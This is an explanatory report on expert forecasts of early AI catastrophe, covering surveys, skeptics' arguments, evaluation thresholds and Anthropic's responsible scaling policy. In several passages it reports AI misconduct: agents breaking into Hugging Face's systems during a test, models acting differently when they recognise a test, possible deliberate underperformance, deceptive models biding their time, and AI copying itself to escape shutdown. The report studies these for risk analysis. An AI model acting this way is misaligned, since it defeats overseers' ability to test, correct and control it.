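These numbers are the beliefs of a few well-informed people, who are not a representative sample of any larger group. People who are worried have more reason to publish a number, and journalists have more reason to repeat a high number than a low one.

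### National security professionals

Officials who would have to respond to a disaster are a useful comparison because most of them don't work on AI safety. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people in the United States between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

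The respondents were much less worried about mass deaths. When asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050, 40% gave it a chance of 5% or more, and about a quarter gave it 10% or more, so the median was below 5%. Many respondents must have thought that AI could escape human control without killing that many people, or had a fairly mild loss of control in mind. Some might have counted an AI agent that copied itself to a few servers and was hard to remove.

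Respondents' median probability that AI would escape human control within ten years was 33%, and half of them gave that figure or a higher one. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen.

Among respondents who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. That share may depend as much on how little risk they would accept as on how much they expected. Some respondents declined to name an acceptable level.

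The sample probably leans toward people who already cared about AI risk. The institute recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 350 people it invited, 111 completed the survey. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, funded the work. But most of the summer's news about AI agents breaking into outside systems came after the survey closed, so the same people might give higher answers now.

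### Earlier surveys

The best-known earlier forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. The organizers asked separately about human extinction and about the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, as Ezra Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

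The median expert gave AI a 0.35% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, according to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The superforecasters gave 0.01%, 0.7% and 2.1%. The experts' estimate was 35 times as high as the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about 6 times as high for 2100.

The experts' long-run figures from 2022 are close to those that LEAP's experts gave in 2026 for a scenario of rapid progress. The comparison is loose, because the people were different and the 2022 forecasts didn't assume rapid progress. Still, four years of fast improvement in AI do not seem to have made experts expect many more deaths by 2100.

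The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much toward the other after further discussion.

Experts give higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters for nuclear war as well as for AI. In a later study of nuclear war, experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, while superforecasters gave 1%. Experts may know about dangers that superforecasters overlook, or they may overestimate the risk because they spend so much time thinking about disasters.

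### The figures side by side

All figures are medians unless the table states otherwise. The 15% for LEAP's smaller disaster comes from combining two of the panel's answers.

| Source | Date of survey | Who was asked | What counts | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | 89 experts and 80 superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | None | Experts 0.35%, superforecasters 0.01% |
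| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years | None | 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 AI risk experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | No new precautions | Mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% |
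| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | 111 US national security professionals | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | None | 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | The same group | AI kills at least 10 million people | 2050 | None | Below 5% |
| LEAP | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | Slow or rapid progress | 0.08% if slow, 1% if rapid |
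| LEAP | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | None | About 15% |

None of these surveys gives the chance that AI will kill 1 million people by 2030. LEAP's figures imply that it should lie between the risk of losing a tenth of humanity and the roughly 15% risk of the much smaller disaster, which is a very wide range. The forecasts for human-caused epidemics suggest that it could be several percent if AI substantially helps people trying to make biological weapons.

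### Have these forecasters been right before?

By late 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, language models did much better than most participants had expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

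The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply extending recent trends.

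LEAP's forecasters may be making the same mistake about AI. In April and May 2026, their median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. If the chance were the same every year, the forecast would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year.

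The biology experts made a similar error. Most thought AI would not match expert virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. They expected the risk of a major epidemic to rise fivefold if AI reached that level, which it had already done or was close to doing when they made their forecasts.

These mistakes are a good reason to give more weight to scenarios of rapid progress. Raising the chance of LEAP's rapid scenario from 25% to 75%, while keeping the panel's estimate of the danger given rapid progress the same, would increase the combined risk by 2030 from about 0.3% to about 0.8%. Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve could still be right that catastrophe is unlikely, for instance because they expect people to respond well.

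### Very small probabilities

People are bad at judging the probability of rare events, and their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one Forecasting Research Institute experiment, members of the public who had to answer with a percentage put the chance of human extinction this century at a few percent. Others saw examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was far below one in a million.

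Experts and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but they may have a milder version of the same problem. In everyday speech, "1%" often means "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Someone who feels that way about a catastrophe by 2030 might write down 1%, even if more careful thought would have led them to 0.1% or 3%. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but here the expected number of deaths is 30 times higher at 3% than at 0.1%.

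Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Excluding those who answered exactly zero, the lowest 5% of participants put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about one in a million or less, while the highest 5% put it at 37% or more.

Taking the median helps on ordinary questions. In the tournament, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. If there is a 10% chance that the most worried tenth of experts are right, and they think the risk is 40%, their view alone adds four percentage points to the expected risk. The median could stay at 1% whether those experts said 4% or 40%.

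### What short-term accuracy says about catastrophe

The institute found no meaningful relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and how worried they were about existential risks. Their accuracy so far therefore can't settle the disagreement.

The test was small, with 38 questions, and only a few were about AI. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can do well on such questions by always predicting that nothing unusual will occur. That habit would also lead the forecaster to underestimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

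More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but if that year ends without a catastrophe, we will still have little evidence about who was right about early risk. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 and another gives 5%. If none occurs, someone who had trusted them equally should favor the first by only 51 to 49.

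## Why do some experts think an early catastrophe very unlikely?

Skeptics doubt an early catastrophe mainly because institutions adopt powerful technology slowly, killing or controlling a large part of humanity is hard, defenders can use AI too, and nobody has a tested model that connects capable AI to a catastrophe.

The best-known skeptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they accept that AI could change society enormously. But they expect the change to take decades, and they think people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They reject predictions of a fast takeoff and call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

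Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still see a 10% chance of much faster development, so their essay doesn't directly contradict Christiano, who was worried about the less likely, early outcomes.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to use them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A company can release a new model in a day, but a hospital then has to buy a product based on it, test the product, retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

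These experts think people adopt AI most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop, partly because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could expand testing on real roads.

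*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, is the fullest reply. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having formally adopted it. The users who matter most in the project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately.

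The economic evidence from 2026 favors the skeptics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported year-on-year growth of 2.1% in output per hour in the third quarter, at the low end of the range over the previous two years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Even the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is not a normal technology, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects on jobs have been slow.

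Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies, as METR found at Anthropic. AI can also cause harm before it is adopted, as shown by the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't rely on slow adoption to prevent deliberate misuse. An attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, they point out in their 2026 reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Slow adoption is therefore most reassuring about failures in military and other critical systems, since these failures require institutions to give AI important jobs. Even there, adoption may not stay slow. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

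### The difficulty of killing or controlling so many people

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause more than 50 times as many deaths as the Covid-19 pandemic did in 2020 and 2021, and extinction would be even harder to cause. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organization RAND studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. They concluded that this would be extremely hard, because people are numerous, widely spread and adaptable, but they couldn't rule it out.

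An AI trying to cause extinction would need to control dangerous physical systems and to deceive people or persuade them to help. It would also have to keep running without people, which is a serious obstacle in the next five years because computers depend on human workers to run power stations, make chips and repair equipment. An AI trying to survive would therefore have a strong reason to keep those workers alive.

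This is a good argument against early extinction, but a weaker one against a smaller catastrophe. A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen can succeed even if the AI doesn't survive. An AI that needs people to maintain it could also take control of the world and keep them alive.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence alone wouldn't give AI the power to cause a catastrophe. People decide what it controls, and they would first expect it to prove itself in less important jobs. An AI that misunderstood instructions or lacked common sense would fail at those jobs long before anyone trusted it with a power grid.

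That process would catch an incompetent AI but might miss a deceptive one. Models are getting better at telling tests from real use, so a model with harmful goals could behave well until it had more power. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage. In ordinary computer security, people assume that they know who is on their side and that their enemies will put limited effort into attacking them. An intelligence agency can't assume either, so it also has to check whether its own staff are spies.

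The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and other controls can work while AI is close to human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. The two sides disagree about how long AI will stay close enough to human level for such controls to be enough.

Some skeptics think superintelligent AI will remain hypothetical for a long time. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build it or even whether it is possible. He thinks that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough, and that the hope of AI designing better AI is a recycled idea from the 1960s.

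The age of the idea isn't evidence against it, and METR's assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. But Newport is right that this speedup doesn't show superintelligence is close. Research could get faster for a while and then run short of new ideas, data or computing power.

### Defenders have the same tools

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of technology that helped defenders is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software many unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download one, including attackers. But they became mainly a defensive tool because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and the security industry paid for much of the development.

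Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the same transition to be painless with AI. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. The two researchers think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and they want governments to pay for better defenses.

In biology, they would focus on the steps that AI can't do for an attacker. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and governments could track who has access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts could also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defenses. All of these measures would also help against biological attacks that don't involve AI.

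The main weakness in this argument is that slow adoption of new technology protects people from some accidents but leaves them exposed to attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that institutions such as hospitals are slow to adopt it.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting AI models wouldn't give defenders much time either, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They also admit that the US government has invested too little in defense, which they say is because it struggles to get many agencies and legislators to work together. Their case that society can defend itself is therefore stronger than any case that it will do so within five years.

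The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hugging Face's security team stopped OpenAI's agents, but only after the agents had broken in. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. Anthropic's decision is also a reason to think a few months' warning can be useful, at least while the companies with the strongest models are willing to withhold them.

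Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. AI may help scientists design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it while the disease spreads.

### How much do the probabilities tell us?

Narayanan and Kapoor think a useful probability needs a basis. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophes have no similar record and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude.

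Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research could show that it was zero all along. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but more observations then ruled out nearly all of that risk. They put a catastrophe from misaligned AI in this category, but not nuclear war.

The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. Forecasts of nuclear war also depend on judgment and vary widely. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold.

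The AI Futures Project's other example is Covid-19. In early March 2020, some people thought the worst outcomes were unlikely because most of the world doesn't usually change quickly, even though they couldn't say what would stop the virus. The project acknowledges that some scares come to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argues that being very unsure about a danger doesn't justify acting as if you were certain of safety.

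The skeptics are right that the numbers are imprecise. Saeri and colleagues say that their Delphi figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They warn that small changes to their definitions of harm could move some risks above or below 10%.

But the same criticism applies to very low estimates. Without a record or a model, a forecaster can't justify 0.01% any better than 10%. The lack of a model is a reason to be uncertain about early catastrophe, not to think it very unlikely.

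The asteroid also shows that a speculative risk can be worth acting on. A 2% chance was enough for astronomers to keep observing it until they knew more. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major policy goal.

### What skeptics thought AI couldn't do

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They thought AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that much of what happens in these areas depends on chance, and that people are already close to the limit of what skill can achieve.

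The forecasting prediction has barely held so far. Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that some people who build such systems say they are making large profits on prediction markets. He believes them, but says that one especially successful investor might have been lucky.

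Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts a tie if both teams are near the limit. But a tie would also occur if AI were improving quickly and happened to be overtaking people in 2026. Results from the next year or two should show which explanation is right.

Their prediction about persuasion looks weaker. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against a person's interests, so the result doesn't strictly refute the prediction. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

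Narayanan and Kapoor also thought there were relatively few real-world mental tasks in which AI could far outperform people, as it had in chess. Mathematics now looks like one of them, since AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. AI can also do very large software tasks when a computer can easily check the result.

Their theory can partly explain these successes, because proofs and programs, like chess, are easy to check. But these successes are large exceptions, and software is a big part of AI research. The results are much weaker evidence of how fast AI will improve at tasks that can only be tested in the real world.

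Many readers adopted the view in *AI as Normal Technology* after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called this strange, because their argument never depended on the quality of a single product. For the same reason, one impressive result doesn't refute the whole theory.

### What AI researchers worry about

Skeptics sometimes point out that few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024, they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories.

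| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Several smaller categories overlap with existential risk, including advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety. Adding these and alignment to the 3.4% gives 12%, though the true share is probably somewhat lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. Even by this broad definition, roughly nine in ten researchers named something else.

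Researchers were also optimistic overall. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey.

The result seems to conflict with *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The median estimate in that survey was a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

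The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. A researcher might be nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation and also think it has a 5% chance of causing extinction. That researcher could reasonably name misinformation when asked for one worry, because it is already happening. Even if every researcher ranked extinction second, none would have named it in the 2024 survey.

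The Delphi study shows the same difference. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts for their top three concerns, only 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Yet the specialists who rated dangerous capabilities gave them the highest chance of catastrophe of any category. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in expected severity. Part of the difference may arise because all the experts chose top concerns, but only specialists rated severity.

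*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of US voters in a July 2023 poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People can agree with that without thinking extinction is likely or worrying about it much.

Each of the two large surveys has critics. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain the researchers are. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to take part.

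AI Impacts defends its methods in its *FAQ*, noting that 15% of the people it invited responded, compared with about 4% for the 2024 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for that survey, but that matches the number of people who started it. They sent 99,516 invitations and analyzed 4,260 responses, which is 4.3%.

How much experts know about AI safety research may also affect their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about this research were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments for the risk may make people more worried, but people who already find those arguments unconvincing also have less reason to study them.

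Both large surveys are now more than two years old, and neither asked about catastrophe within five years. The 2024 result shows that extinction is not most researchers' main concern about AI, but they may not consider the risk negligible.

### What could settle the disagreement

Both sides accept that AI has had modest economic effects so far and that attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Slow productivity growth would therefore be weak evidence against an early catastrophe, since those who fear one expect the most important changes to begin inside AI companies.

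Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the worried side's view into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams notes that each prediction combines a direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale. Skeptics can accept much of the predicted direction while expecting the changes to take far longer.

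The disagreements about the next five years come down to these questions. The thresholds are only suggestions, but results well above or below them would be hard for one side to explain:

- **Will AI research keep accelerating?** Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate in late 2026. A rate of four times or more by the end of 2028 would support the worried side. If it were still about two, despite much better models, bottlenecks would be the likely reason.
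- **Will AI's skill spread to work that computers can't easily check?** Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about forecasting if AI beat the best human teams by a clear margin for two years in a row. They would look right if the tie continued through 2031 while AI kept improving at mathematics and software.
- **Will institutions give AI control of dangerous systems?** Slow adoption would offer little protection if, by the end of 2031, a major power let AI choose and attack human targets, or run a national power grid, without a person approving its important decisions.
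- **Will defenders keep up?** An AI-assisted cyberattack that cut off power, water or hospital care for a million people for more than a week would be strong evidence that they had not. If powerful hacking models became freely available and serious attacks stayed about as rare as before, the skeptics would have been right.
- **Can people still stop an AI that escapes?** In 2026, they could. The skeptics' case would be much weaker if an AI copied itself to outside computers and kept running for a month while its developer tried to shut it down.

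## Would clear warning signs come first?

A government can safely wait for better evidence only if a clear warning comes before a catastrophe and leaves enough time to act. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano thought "stronger signs of dangerous capabilities" would probably appear early enough to act on, and that realistic rules could then lead developers to manage the danger or pause.

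Christiano was more confident about one warning sign. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed the test results that would move the company to ASL-3, the safety level that requires much tighter security. He put the chance of reaching this threshold before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%".

Christiano's guess that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold depends on such warnings. A tenfold cut would require people to notice the danger in time and respond well in nine out of ten cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe. If the warning comes in time in 95% of those cases, the response also has to succeed about 95% of the time. If the response works only half the time, even with those warnings, the risk falls by less than half. Christiano expected the response to be the harder part, writing in the comments that almost all of the risk came from people failing to manage dangers that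 had already appeared.

Warnings that are reliable on average may still be unreliable for early catastrophes. For example, ten of 100 possible catastrophes might happen within the next few years, and five of the 100 might come without warning. Those five are more likely to be early, because an early catastrophe probably requires AI to be more capable than people had realized. If four of them are early, 40% of the early catastrophes come without warning, compared with about 1% of the later ones. Christiano's phrase "surprisingly soon" refers to these early cases, which are the main reason not to wait.

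Anthropic's first threshold triggered before any catastrophe, when the company applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That fits Christiano's forecast, but Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds by then, and it acted as a precaution, without a test that clearly showed the danger.

### How tests can miss a danger

A good warning test uses a task that is easier than causing a catastrophe, so that AI can do it before it can cause one. A commenter on Christiano's post recommended testing whether an AI could copy itself and keep itself running, because this was probably easier than almost anything catastrophic. But the commenter warned that once AI could do this, there would already be a meaningful chance of catastrophe unless developers had much more thorough tests in place.

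Even a well-chosen test can come too late if AI improves a lot between rounds of testing. Anthropic originally planned to test its models each time their effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. Barnes, replying to Christiano, invited critics to argue that this interval was too long. Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning early, with a safety margin equal to a further sixfold growth in effective compute.

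In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. Anthropic (2026) still explains on its policy updates page that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. The company considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It also lengthened the time between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic in late 2026, six months brings as much progress as a year did before.

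AI models' hacking ability has since risen very quickly. The security company Palo Alto Networks tried Claude Mythos and other new models and called them "a step-change in capability", according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The company found that three weeks of analysis by the models matched a year of manual testing. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against hacking, so it could benefit from overstating the threat, but AISI's tests of Mythos also suggest a large increase in ability.

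Tests can also underestimate a model because the testers fail to bring out its full abilities. Barnes had helped to draft rules for Anthropic meant to prevent this. Under these rules, testers gave the model good scaffolding and fine-tuned it on similar tasks, then spent about $1,000 on computing for each test task. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time. A year later, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

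A newer difficulty is that the best models are outgrowing the tests. Once a model completes nearly every task, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. Harder tasks take longer to write, and evaluators have to pay skilled people to attempt them to find out how hard they are. This kind of problem is why METR could barely measure Mythos. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) draw on METR's tests of public models and conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

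Anthropic had the same trouble in February 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

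Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and Schoen and colleagues also showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

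This matters most for tests of what a model chooses to do. It distorts a test of what a model *can* do only if the model deliberately performs badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its assessment that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

### Models that outsiders don't see

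AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no plans to sell, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face break-in was another example.

People who can see only the public models may misjudge how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to believe. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

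The acceleration surprised well-informed outsiders. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Even METR had only indirect evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the models itself. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's extensive redactions forced readers to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

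### METR's review of the August risk report

Public information can lag behind events by about a month. Anthropic's report published on August 14, for example, covered the period up to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but still by less than a factor of two.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

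In its November 5 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had criticized Anthropic's assessment of this risk once before, in May, when it found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion and gave too little attention to acceleration that could come before full automation.

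The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold. Readers learned this only 113 days after the July cutoff. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in that time as they used to in seven and a half months. Outsiders would have waited even longer if Anthropic had not given METR access.

A more basic problem is that nobody can measure the acceleration precisely, which makes a threshold of exactly two hard to use. Even METR, with its unusual access, could give only a wide range for October. A company could cross the threshold and honestly deny it for months.

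The definition of the threshold also matters. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the overall progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In Cotra's simple model, researchers who are twice as productive make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast, which makes overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Doubling overall progress takes roughly a tenfold increase in productivity. A threshold based on productivity would have given a much earlier warning, though that warning might have been a false alarm if the extra productivity had led to little real progress.

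### When people see the warning and carry on

A warning is useless if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's staff, for example, received an alert about their agents weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but let the test continue.

A company can also respond to a warning but leave gaps in its protections. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026, leaving 133 million chats unfiltered. Contractors are presumably easier to identify than members of the public, so the gap was less dangerous than a public one. Still, it lasted eleven months at a company that had made these protections central to its safety policy.

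The people who notice a danger may also lack the power to stop the work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a model's use without top executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to decisions about releasing a model.

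### What happened to the promise to pause

Responsible scaling policies were meant to settle in advance how companies would respond to warning signs. Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

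Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the most significant revision of the policy so far. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told *Business Insider* that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could backfire. According to a passage of its policy quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic now plans to delay its work only if its leaders believe both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

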